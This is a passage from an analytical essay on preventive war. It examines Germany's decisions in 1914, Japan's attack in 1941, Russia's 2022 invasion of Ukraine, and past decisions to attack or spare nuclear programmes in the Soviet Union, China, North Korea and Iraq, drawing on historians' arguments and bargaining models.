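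On 5 July the Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador that Russia was not ready for war and that he would be sorry if Austria let such a favourable moment pass. That afternoon he met the chancellor and several generals. One of them, his adjutant General Plessen, wrote in his diary that they thought Austria should move against Serbia as soon as possible and that the Russians "will not join in after all" (World News Research, *The Blank Check*). Moltke was away at a spa and took no part. The men at the meeting took Russia's weakness as a sign that promising to support Austria was fairly safe. This reasoning is consistent with fear of Russia's strength by 1917, but also with opportunism.

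A few days earlier the Kaiser had scribbled "Now or never!" on a report from his ambassador in Vienna, who had been advising the Austrians against hasty steps. Moran takes the note as evidence of how much the mood in Berlin had changed. It probably is, but the Kaiser went on to write that Austria must dispose of the Serbs, and he did not mention Russia's growing army.

German leaders had tried some of the alternatives to war before 1914. They had held Austria back in earlier Balkan crises, and in 1913 they passed the largest peacetime increase in the army's history. The war ministry had turned down part of the general staff's request, partly because it did not want so many middle-class officers. In July 1914 German leaders rejected Britain's proposal for a conference. On 28 July the Kaiser decided that Serbia's answer to the Austrian ultimatum removed every reason for war, and suggested that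 Austria stop after occupying Belgrade. Bethmann passed the idea to Vienna late and in a weaker form. There is little sign that anyone in July compared war with the obvious alternative of expanding the army again and adopting a more defensive plan.

By 29 July Moltke was making a different argument. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to Bethmann, he pressed for mobilisation because Germany's neighbours were already preparing and its position was getting worse by the day. The document's editors call this preemptive, and they are right about the timescale, since in May he had argued in terms of years. They also connect it to a growing fatalism among officers who thought Germany had been losing ground since the beginning of the century.

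In the early hours of 30 July Bethmann was still urging Vienna to accept mediation. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation. Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, so Germany could hardly wait after that, and its leaders might have declared war on 1 August even if none of them had worried about Russia's strength in 1917. If the preventive motive made a difference, it did so mainly in early July, when they chose to risk war.

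The hardest problem for the preventive explanation is that Germany's other motives might have been enough. Austria-Hungary was Germany's only important ally, and many in Berlin thought it would not last as a great power if it left the murder of Franz Ferdinand unpunished. That might have been a sufficient reason for the blank cheque. Germany had restrained the same ally in 1912 and 1913, which suggests that concern for the alliance was not enough by itself. But no one had murdered the heir to the throne then, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the Russian arms programme.

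John Vasquez, in *Was the first world war a preventive war?* (2014), applies a stricter standard, under which the war counts as preventive only if the preventive motive was the primary cause and any other causes were clearly secondary to it. He looks for a different explanation in the conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. By his standard the war is hard to call preventive, because nobody has shown that Germany's concern for Austria was secondary to its fear of Russia, though Germany might not have gone to war without that fear.

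### Expansion, fear or miscalculation

Fischer, whose work in the German archives set off the modern debate in the 1960s, held that Germany's leaders used the crisis to make a bid for expansion. His best-known evidence is the September Programme of 9 September 1914, in which Bethmann's office proposed taking territory from France, making Belgium a dependent state, pushing Russia back from the German border and setting up a customs union under German leadership. Fischer later argued that Germany had been heading for such a war since the meeting of December 1912. He refused to call the war preventive because he saw no Russian intention to attack.

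The September Programme was written after the war began, and a government that thinks it is about to win will list gains that it would not have started a war for. Fischer answered that German businessmen and officials had been discussing many of these aims before the war. But a government that feared Russia would also have wanted to push it back from the border, so we cannot tell from the programme which motive came first.

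The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks that fear came first. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that major wars, in which all the great powers fight at full intensity and some may cease to exist as states, typically begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. In his account, if there are only two great powers, the declining state may attack even when it is no stronger than its rival. If there are several, it will start a major war only if it has a marked military lead over each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them. Levy summarises two further reasons why having several great powers discourages preventive war: the declining state is more likely to find allies who can deter its rival later, and a costly war would leave it vulnerable to a third power.

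Copeland also separates military power from economic power and from potential power, such as population and natural resources. He argues that a state has most to fear when it leads in military power but trails in the other two, because its rival can later build a larger army than it can match. Germany in 1914 fits this description fairly well, since it had the strongest army in Europe while Russia had more than twice as many people. But Germany still had the larger industrial economy, so the argument also requires that its leaders expected Russia to keep growing fast.

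Copeland's boldest claim is that Bethmann wanted a major war in July 1914 and steered the crisis towards it, delaying mobilisation until Russia had mobilised and could take the blame. Müller wrote in his diary on 1 August that the government had done well at making Germany look like the victim of an attack. This supports Copeland's claim that Berlin wanted Russia to be blamed, but a government that had blundered into war would have wanted that too. Bethmann's appeals to Vienna on 30 July are harder for Copeland to explain, and he has to treat them as largely for show. If both the threats and the appeals for peace count as evidence that Bethmann wanted war, it is hard to see what document could show that he didn't.

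Levy agrees that Berlin had a preventive motive, but asks why Russia did not make concessions to gain time. In Fearon's model, a rising state would give up almost anything to avoid being attacked while it is still vulnerable. *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), by Levy and the historian William Mulligan, considers Germany's fears together with Russia's response to them. Russia had given way to Austria and Germany over Bosnia in 1909. When its ministers met on 24 July 1914, they concluded that earlier concessions had only encouraged further demands.

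Abandoning Serbia would also have been an unusually bad way for Russia to gain time, because Austria could then have moved the troops it kept facing Serbia to the Russian border. Powell's point about strategic territory applies here.

In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark gives more weight to decisions in Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris, including France's assurances to Russia, and argues that no single government was guilty of the war. He accepts that German leaders feared Russia's growth, but says they also saw the crisis as a test of Russian intentions. In his account, they reasoned that if Russia was willing to fight over Serbia before its army was ready, it must want a war anyway, and Germany would do better to fight now.

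### Did Berlin expect a local war?

Moran takes a middle position. He thinks Germany wanted a confrontation in the Balkans that would break the alliance between France and Russia, and was willing to risk a continental war to get it. He adds that nobody in Berlin seriously expected Russia to make the necessary concessions. That claim is hard to reconcile with Plessen's diary, or with Jagow telling Lichnowsky that the more firmly Austria and Germany acted, the more likely Russia was to keep quiet. The Kaiser's departure on his usual summer cruise on 6 July is weaker evidence against that claim, because the chancellor wanted everything to look normal.

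If German leaders expected a local war, Copeland is wrong about what they wanted, but they may still have had a preventive motive. Jagow thought Russia would keep quiet because it was not ready to fight, and he expected it to be ready within a few years. On that view, Austria could defeat Serbia without Russian interference only if it acted soon. Fear of decline could then have led Berlin to gamble on a local war and accept a continental one if the gamble failed. This reading fits the documents better than a plan for continental war does, because it explains why German leaders hoped Russia would stay out but were willing to fight if it did not.

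### Earlier chances and familiar talk

Sceptics of the preventive explanation ask why Germany did not attack earlier, when it had a better chance of winning. In 1905 Russia was losing to Japan and facing a revolution, and in 1909 it was too weak to resist over Bosnia. But a preventive motive depends on what a state expects to lose by waiting, and in 1909 Germany could wait a year or two without its chances changing much. It also got its way over Bosnia without fighting.

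This answer is less convincing for 1905, because anyone could have guessed that Russia would eventually recover. Copeland's theory implies that a state will wait until its military power peaks, but the evidence that German leaders were doing so is mixed. In 1912 Tirpitz wanted to wait until the navy was ready, while Moltke did not want to wait at all.

Another objection is that generals regularly called for war. German officers pressed for a war against Russia in 1887, and Bismarck refused. Moltke's Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, proposed war against Serbia 25 times in 1913, by the historian Hew Strachan's count. If general staffs call for war nearly every year, their calls do little to explain why war came in one particular year.

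Some of the army's arguments for war in 1914 were also about current advantages, which would have appealed just as much to an opportunist. In *Epilogue*, the conclusion to his history of the German navy's war planning, Lambi says the army saw the crisis as the chance for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. It thought its artillery and rifles were better than the enemy's, and that the French army was in poor shape because it was changing from two years of military service to three.

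The best reply is that by July 1914 the forecast had spread beyond the army. Bismarck had rejected his generals' argument, but Jagow, the foreign secretary, repeated it in a letter to an ambassador. Jagow had, by his own account, refused to act on it only two months earlier.

### A good year for everyone

The political scientist Jack Snyder complicates all these readings in *Better Now Than Later* (2014) by pointing out that all the continental great powers seem to have thought 1914 a better year to fight than a later one. This is odd, because if Germany's chances against Russia and France were going to get worse, those two countries' chances were going to get better, and they should have preferred to wait.

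The governments were worried about different things, which is part of the explanation. Austria feared Serbia's growth and its appeal to the empire's own Slavs. French leaders were not sure that their three-year service law would last, or that a stronger Russia would still need them. For France, a war that began in the Balkans had the advantage that Russia was certain to fight. Russia knew that Turkey was about to receive modern battleships, which would threaten Russia's position in the Black Sea. Several states can decline at once if each is measured against a different rival, and a state can also fear losing an ally.

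Germany and Russia each expected worse odds in a later war against the other, but they could not both have been right. Levy suggests several explanations for such a mismatch: one side may have misjudged the shift in power, the two may have been watching different parts of military power, or domestic politics may have shaped their estimates. Snyder attributes much of it to military planners' biases and to nationalism. Whichever explanation is right, a model in which two states agree about how power is shifting leaves out something important about 1914.

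Snyder's puzzle also means that the preventive motive alone cannot explain why Germany's choices mattered so much. Moran answers that Germany was the power best placed to stop a Balkan crisis from spreading. It had done so before, but in July 1914 it encouraged Austria instead.

Archival records show that German leaders expected that by about 1917 they could no longer win a two-front war, that they said so to one another before the fighting began, and that this made them more willing to risk war. Historians still disagree, mostly from the same documents, about whether they would have taken that risk without the assassination in Sarajevo and their fear for Austria, and the records do not show that they would have.

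## Japan in 1941 and Russia in 2022

German leaders in 1914 thought they could still win a war. Few of Japan's leaders in 1941 expected to defeat the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, but they attacked it on 7 December. The theory has trouble explaining this attack, because a state that would probably lose a war today gives up little by waiting until it would almost certainly lose. This also helps to explain why weak states so seldom attack stronger ones. Russia was the stronger side when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but its leaders seem to have badly misjudged how easily it would win.

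### Oil and warships

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. It imported about 90 per cent of its oil, mostly from the United States. In late July 1941 its troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's American assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) estimates that Japan had enough oil left for 18 to 24 months of normal use.

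War would use up Japan's oil faster. On 30 October the head of the cabinet's Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, gave ministers and military chiefs a forecast for a war starting in early December. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a Japanese account written after the war, reproduces his figures. Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil stored at home, and Suzuki assumed that Japan would capture the southern oilfields within four or five months.

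| Year of war | Expected production (tons) | Stock at end of year (tons) | Implied use per month (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 850,000 | 2,550,000 | 560,000 |
| Second | 2,600,000 | 150,000 | 420,000 |
| Third | 5,300,000 | 700,000 | 400,000 |

By these figures, Japan would have had only enough oil for about eleven days at the end of the second year. With no new production, its stock would have lasted about fifteen months at the first year's rate of use.

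Other estimates differed. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Suzuki had warned in September, in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941), that the reserve would run out by the following June or July. He may have excluded fuel already held by the army and navy, as his Cabinet Planning Board had done in its July report, *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941). In that report, the board estimated that the remaining heavy oil would last about six weeks and ordinary gasoline two and a half months.

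The Japanese navy was also falling behind the American navy. Record gives its tonnage in late 1941 as 70 per cent of the American total. The Japanese expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, even before any losses. In November, Nagano used a slightly higher ratio, 7.5 to 10, and pointed out that 40 per cent of the American fleet was in the Atlantic, so by his figures Japan was ahead in the Pacific by 7.5 to 6.

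Japan would have lost its naval lead in the Pacific even without the oil embargo. In July 1940, a year before the embargo, Congress had voted to enlarge the American navy by 70 per cent. The shipbuilding programme gave Japan a reason to fight within a year or two, and the embargo shortened that to months.

### From the September conference to Pearl Harbor

Japan's ministers and military chiefs settled policy at liaison conferences, and the Emperor then approved it at more formal imperial conferences. Under the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, took this as a decision for war, but according to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, the prime minister, Prince Konoye, apparently did not.

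A briefing paper for the September conference described the commitment problem almost exactly. It argued that if Japan made concessions to gain a temporary peace, the United States would grow stronger and then "demand more and more concessions on our part".

On 24 September the two chiefs of staff asked for a final decision by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by the middle of March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north. Konoye called five ministers together on 12 October to try to win more time. According to a record of the meeting held by JACAR, a Japanese government archive, the foreign minister thought an agreement was possible if Japan withdrew troops from China. Tojo strongly opposed this. Konoye resigned within days and Tojo replaced him. The Emperor instructed Tojo to reconsider the whole question without regard to the September decision.

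The new government reconsidered it and asked, among other things, whether to wait until March 1942. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941) records its answers. The government judged March better diplomatically, because Germany would by then have weakened Britain and the Soviet Union further, but concluded that waiting that long would make an attack "absolutely impossible" militarily. The Americans and British were adding about 4,000 men a month to their garrisons in the Philippines and Malaya, and would finish eleven new air bases there early in 1942. The military view won, and the conference recommended war by early December.

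On 5 November an imperial conference gave the diplomats until midnight on 1 December. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent a note demanding that Japan leave China and Indochina, and on 1 December the Emperor's advisers agreed to war. The record of these last days is less reliable than the earlier papers, because some of it comes from Tojo's testimony at his trial, where he had a strong reason to say that Japan had no choice.

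### What the leaders thought of their chances

In his statement to the September conference, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Nagano said that Japan had no means of conquering the United States or breaking its will to fight. He thought Japan would probably win a single great naval battle close to home, but that the Americans would then turn to a long war. He expected them to be so well prepared by the second half of 1942 that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them.

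Record also quotes Nagano as saying that month that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in, and would rather go down fighting. Writers often cite this remark as evidence that the Japanese were fatalists. It does not appear in his prepared statement, in which he argues from dates and stockpiles and urges the government to avoid war if it can.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, was gloomier. He told Konoye in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. About two months before Pearl Harbor he wrote that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success. Yet he had planned the attack himself and threatened to resign if the navy did not adopt the plan. *Operational Plans of the Japanese Navy against the United States* reports that players in secret war games in September 1941 put the odds of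 finding the American fleet at anchor at about even, and expected to lose two or three aircraft carriers. Yamamoto aimed only to keep that fleet away from South-East Asia for six months.

Tojo talked less about winning than about what would happen if Japan did nothing. He said in November that Japan would have no oil for military use in two years, and feared that it would become "a third-class nation" if it "just sat tight". He also admitted that a long war would not be to Japan's advantage. According to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, the navy minister told the liaison conference of 1 November that Japan had a very good chance in the early battles but that he was doubtful if the war reached a third year, which was similar to the admirals' forecast.

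Japan's leaders were more optimistic about how the war would end. They planned to seize the south, fortify the islands around it and inflict such heavy losses at each one that the Americans would settle. They also hoped that Germany would defeat Britain. Many of them thought Americans were too soft and divided for a long war, which was a worse mistake than any in the oil forecasts.

### Why a weaker state attacked

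In Fearon's model, a declining state may attack even if it is the weaker one. Suppose that in the worked example its chance of winning will fall from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Fighting now is worth 2 and waiting is worth at most 1, so it attacks. But it would keep the peace if its losses from war exceeded a fifth of the prize's value. The state that began with a 60 per cent chance would fight even if its losses were as high as half the prize's value. A weak state therefore attacks only if it expects small losses from war or thinks peace is worth very little.

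The value of peace depends on what the rising state offers, and in the model it offers everything it has this year to gain time. In November 1941 Admiral Stark, the head of the US Navy, and General Gerow, the army's chief war planner, similarly supported a temporary agreement to gain time to fortify the Philippines. China protested, Churchill backed the protest, and the administration never made the offer. One reason may be that many American officials did not believe Japan would attack. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, said that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from an attack. This misjudgement helps to explain why nobody tried harder to reach a settlement, which Japan distrusted because of the commitment problem.

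Copeland gives more weight to long-term economic decline. In a commentary published alongside Levy's, he argues that trade barriers raised during the Depression led Japanese leaders to expect to lose access to raw materials, and that this fear drove them to a desperate preventive war. Japan fits his general theory less well than Germany does because it had no marked military lead over the United States.

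In a passage that Record quotes, the political scientist Scott Sagan calls Japan's 1941 decision to go to war rational and describes a long debate between "two repugnant alternatives". American pressure had left Japan to choose between giving up its empire and fighting a war it would probably lose. Record largely agrees with Sagan, but adds national pride as a cause.

Copeland's and Sagan's explanations are compatible, but they suggest different outcomes if the United States had restored Japan's oil supply. Copeland's emphasis on long-term dependence suggests that war would probably have come later anyway, while oil might have kept the peace if Japan fought because it lacked a tolerable choice, as Sagan argues. In its last proposal, Japan offered to advance no further in South-East Asia in return for oil, trade and an end to American interference in China, which gives Sagan's explanation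 some support. The shrinking naval ratio supports Copeland's, since a deal over oil would not have changed it.

Neither explanation shows why Japan could not leave China, which might have ended the embargo. Domestic politics explains this better. By December 1941 about 180,000 Japanese soldiers had died there. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's book on the decision, reports that hardliners argued withdrawal would dishonour these sacrifices. On 14 October Konoye begged Tojo to "give in for a time", and Tojo refused. Levy calls the attack a good example of risk-taking by leaders who expect to lose ground.

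Rivalry between the army and navy made the move toward war harder to stop. The army treated a war with the United States as the navy's responsibility and saw no need to worry unless the navy said plainly that it could not win. The navy never quite said so, and at Konoye's meeting on 12 October the navy minister would not commit himself either way.

Japan meets the tests for a preventive motive better than Germany does. Its leaders forecast a decline, with dates and quantities, and in private gave it as their reason for going to war. They considered and rejected synthetic oil, a delay and a settlement. They also considered attacking only the British and Dutch, but concluded that the United States would certainly join in. They were probably too sure of this, because Roosevelt might have struggled to persuade Congress to fight for European colonies. The attack on Pearl Harbor was partly preemptive,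 because Japan's leaders thought American intervention was unavoidable.

The fourth test is harder because the army had wanted to expand southwards since 1936, so Japan might have attacked South-East Asia at some point even if it had not feared decline. But it is difficult to explain why Japan attacked in December 1941, against such odds, without the oil embargo and the American naval build-up.

### How the embargo set the deadline

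Roosevelt planned to make Japan apply for licences to buy oil and to give the "noose" around its neck "a jerk now and then", not to cut off its oil completely. In October 1940 he had told his advisers that a complete cut-off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But Acheson and other officials who favoured a harder line controlled the licences, and they refused every application. Roosevelt learned of this in August and did not reverse the refusals, for reasons that are still unclear.

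The embargo created a deadline because Japan had enough oil in reserve to seize new oilfields, but only if it moved soon. Suzuki calculated that if Japan waited until March, it would run short in the middle of the second year of war. Each month of negotiation used up oil the navy would need if the talks failed, and preparing for war used still more. By late September the chiefs of staff were setting the timetable for the negotiations.

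Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *Pearl Harbor*, conclude that coercion can lead to war when it "works too well". This fits the autumn of 1941, but the crisis began before the embargo. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, an imperial conference had approved the move into southern Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan had made itself vulnerable by expanding while it still depended on American oil. The embargo made waiting far more harmful to Japan, though it did not create Japan's aims. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* describes the embargo as a complete surprise to the government and the high command.

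### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The preventive explanation of Russia's invasion starts with Ukraine's growing military ties to the West. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine rebuilt its army with Western training and, later, Western weapons. NATO had also promised in 2008 that Ukraine would eventually join. Membership would have been a threshold shift, because attacking Ukraine would then have meant war with the whole alliance. If Russia's leaders expected these ties to deepen, they had reason to think an invasion would get harder every year.

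*Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Smith, 2024) argues that this reasoning helps to explain both Russian and Ukrainian decisions before the invasion. Ukraine could not easily commit its future governments to staying out of Western alliances, and Russia could not easily commit to demanding nothing beyond what Ukraine conceded. *Commitment problems and the failure of the Minsk process* (D'Anieri, 2023) finds a similar difficulty in the 2014 and 2015 agreements meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

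Smith also criticises the claim that NATO "provoked" the invasion. The preventive explanation does not depend on that claim. Russia has nuclear weapons and was in little danger of being invaded, but it stood to lose its power to coerce Ukraine. It could fear that loss even if nobody in the West meant it harm.

President Putin made a preventive argument in the speech announcing the invasion. He said that NATO's military presence in Ukraine was growing and that a clash was only a matter of time. But he also invoked the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, so he had the usual legal reason to describe a threat. Because the speech was meant to justify the war, it is weak evidence of why he started it.

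Putin may have wanted Ukraine regardless of the military trend. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. If he mainly wanted to restore Russian rule, Ukraine's Western-trained army could have affected when he attacked without being the reason he attacked. *Putin Madman or Cunning Strategist* (Vives, 2022) contrasts a calculated strategy of stopping Ukraine's turn to the West with one of rebuilding the Soviet empire while the West was weak. The first strategy is preventive and the second is opportunistic.

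Another explanation is that Putin was protecting his own rule, because a prosperous, democratic Ukraine might have given Russians an example to follow. This would also be a fear about the future, but it would concern his position at home more than Russia's power relative to a rival.

False optimism could have accompanied any of these motives. Russia sent columns towards Kyiv as if it expected the government to fall within days. Johnson (2024), in *The war puzzle revisited*, sees the invasion as a striking case of fear for a country's security combined with overconfidence on the eve of war. A leader may have both if he expects victory to be easy this year but much harder in five years. But the more confident Putin was, the less we can infer from his decision about the strength of his preventive motive, since an easy victory would also have tempted an opportunist.

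RealClearWorld's *Russia's Invasion Coercive Diplomacy Gone Wrong* (2022) suggests that Russia first hoped to get what it wanted by threats and decided to invade only when they failed. This might explain the piecemeal attacks, the poor logistics and the soldiers who did not know they were going to war. But secrecy could explain the soldiers' ignorance equally well, and overconfidence could explain the poor logistics.

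Nobody can apply the second and third tests while the Russian archives are closed, because there are no minutes to show whether expected decline came up in Putin's private discussions or whether he seriously considered living with a better-armed Ukraine. Public statements partly meet the first test, but no internal forecast like Suzuki's or Nagano's is available. The fourth test then becomes guesswork, because several of the other motives look strong enough to have caused the invasion without any fear of decline. The introduction to ProMarket's *An Interview With Chris Blattman on Ukraine and Why We Fight* (2023) lists commitment problems among several causes that could each explain part of the invasion. For now, the evidence does not allow us to rank them.

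### Deterrents that arrive slowly

Pressure meant to restrain a rival can instead give it a reason to act sooner. The embargo did this to Japan, and so did the American build-up in the Philippines. In the autumn of 1941 the United States began sending long-range bombers there to deter a Japanese advance. The force was too small to stop an attack that year but would have been more dangerous later, and Japanese planners cited the growing air strength in the region as a reason to strike by December. Japanese aircraft destroyed most of the bombers on the ground within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

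Western military aid may have had a similar effect on Russia. Before 2022 it was not enough to deter an invasion, but it was likely to make Ukraine harder to defeat later. This is plausible only if the preventive explanation is at least partly right. If Putin mainly wanted to restore an empire, less aid would have made his task easier and might have led him to invade sooner.

Giving a rival more time also carries risks. Unlimited American oil would have helped Japan continue its war in China, and an unarmed Ukraine would have been easier to conquer. The danger of war is greatest when pressure will soon weaken a rival but leaves it able to fight now, and the rival sees no acceptable way to end the pressure (American controls on exports of AI chips to China raise the same concern). In 1941 Japan could have escaped the embargo by leaving China, but its leaders expected the United States to respond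 with further demands.

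## Attacks on nuclear programmes, carried out and refused

Germany, Japan and Russia all went to war, so their cases cannot show how often leaders with similar fears decide against it. Nuclear programmes allow a better comparison because several governments have planned to attack one and then decided not to, and in the older cases historians can read their reasons.

A nuclear weapon is also the clearest example of a threshold shift. An unfinished bomb is useless, but even a country with a weak army can destroy an invader's cities once it has a few bombs and a way to deliver them. The change is hard to undo, and South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Outsiders can often see the change coming years ahead, because it takes a long time to build reactors and the enrichment plants that concentrate the kind of uranium bombs need.

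Governments disagree about where the threshold lies. Some worry about the first test, and others about the first missile that can carry a bomb to their own cities. Israeli leaders have usually set the threshold much earlier, at the point where an enemy could make the material for a bomb whenever it chose.

### The Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, only the United States had atomic weapons. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in these years, but that leaders were often cryptic in advocating it because it meant striking first. By 1950 the argument was public. Time's *Background For War* (1950) made the case for attacking soon. It argued that the United States would probably keep making more bombs than the Soviet Union, but that its effective superiority would never be greater than it was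 then, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centres of American industry. On this view, a country can lose relative power while its lead in weapons is still growing.

Truman's advisers accepted much of this forecast in the National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), the secret paper known as NSC 68. They expected that by 1954 the Soviet Union could do grave damage in a surprise attack. But they doubted that American bombing would make the Soviet government surrender, and they thought its armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack on the Soviet Union repugnant. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

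A roundtable in H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, discusses Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had thought. If he is right, important people did consider preventive war, and American restraint needs another explanation. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the United States might deliberately bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to the country's principles. That December the National Security Council (1954) discussed a new draft of basic security policy, and the version Eisenhower approved soon afterwards rejected preventive war. A later policy report by the council called it unacceptable to both the United States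 and its major allies. The allies had reason to object because the Soviet army would have reached them first.

It is hard to say how much the moral objection mattered, since for several years there was also a military objection. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, and the Soviet Union had few aircraft that could reach America. The military case against war was weaker than in 1950, but Eisenhower still refused. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what anyone would do with a country lying in ruins from the Elbe to Vladivostok. His point was partly moral and partly practical. The bargaining models leave this point out because in them the winner of a war gets something worth having.

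### China, 1963 and 1964

The best-documented refusal came ten years later. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified files to show how seriously the Kennedy administration considered stopping China's nuclear programme by force. Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s, and thought Chinese nuclear weapons would endanger the American position in Asia. One of his officials said he used to wonder aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities.

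In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, ranging from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air strikes and the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, a hawk who signed the covering memo, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate and might not keep to a test ban it had signed under duress. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

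The Soviet Union would not cooperate. Its ambassador declined to discuss the matter in May 1963, and in July Premier Khrushchev told an American envoy that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. Taiwan's government was more willing and proposed landing commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, where the Americans thought China had a plutonium reactor, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba two years before. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

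Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in a 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, and that China would have to stay cautious because American weapons could reach it while its own could not reach America. In April 1964 he warned that the United States might not know where all the targets for an attack were. He thought a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. The one large benefit he saw was that India would lose its immediate reason to build a bomb.

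Some officials thought he was too relaxed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, expected much greater political consequences than he did. George Rathjens, an arms control official, pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China. Rathjens's point is a good objection to judging a threshold shift by counting weapons.

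On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites alone. They left open striking the sites if the two countries were already fighting. Johnson agreed the same day. He was campaigning for election as the peace candidate, and he did not want the war in Vietnam to become a war with China. Burr and Richelson cannot say how much the election influenced his decision.

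China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had assumed that it would use plutonium and had not expected a test before 1965. The bomb used enriched uranium, partly from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. Sabotage at Baotou would have left Lanzhou running. China did not become more aggressive after the test, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. India did test a bomb in 1974, so the benefit Robert Johnson saw had some basis, although delaying China's bomb by a few years might not have changed India's decision. In August 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, the Soviet Union threatened the sites it had earlier declined to discuss, but it did not attack them.

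### North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had the Pentagon plan an air strike. The planners knew where the target was and were confident they could destroy it without spreading radioactivity.

They were much less confident about what would happen next. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders estimated that the first three months of a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. Perry put the plan aside. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and in October the American and North Korean governments signed an agreement that froze the reactor in return for fuel and new power stations.

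The freeze lasted about eight years, longer than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China. But North Korea secretly worked on enrichment, the agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Someone who thinks the United States should have attacked in 1994 can fairly say that North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold anyway, but they would also have to argue that preventing this was worth a war on that scale.

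### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Prime Minister Begin said that Iraq meant to use it to make bombs. Israel had first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure, as the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* recounts. Its leaders had limited time to strike, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. But Begin also faced an election three weeks later and feared that his successor would not act. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate.

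Supporters of the raid on Osiraq say that it ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. But in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the attack had mixed effects. It set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a slower and harder technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

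Her finding is strong evidence that the raid did not remove the danger, but weaker evidence that Israel would have been safer if it had not attacked. Iraq might have started a weapons programme a few years later anyway, with a working reactor and more experienced staff, and nobody can tell from what happened after 1981 whether it would have.

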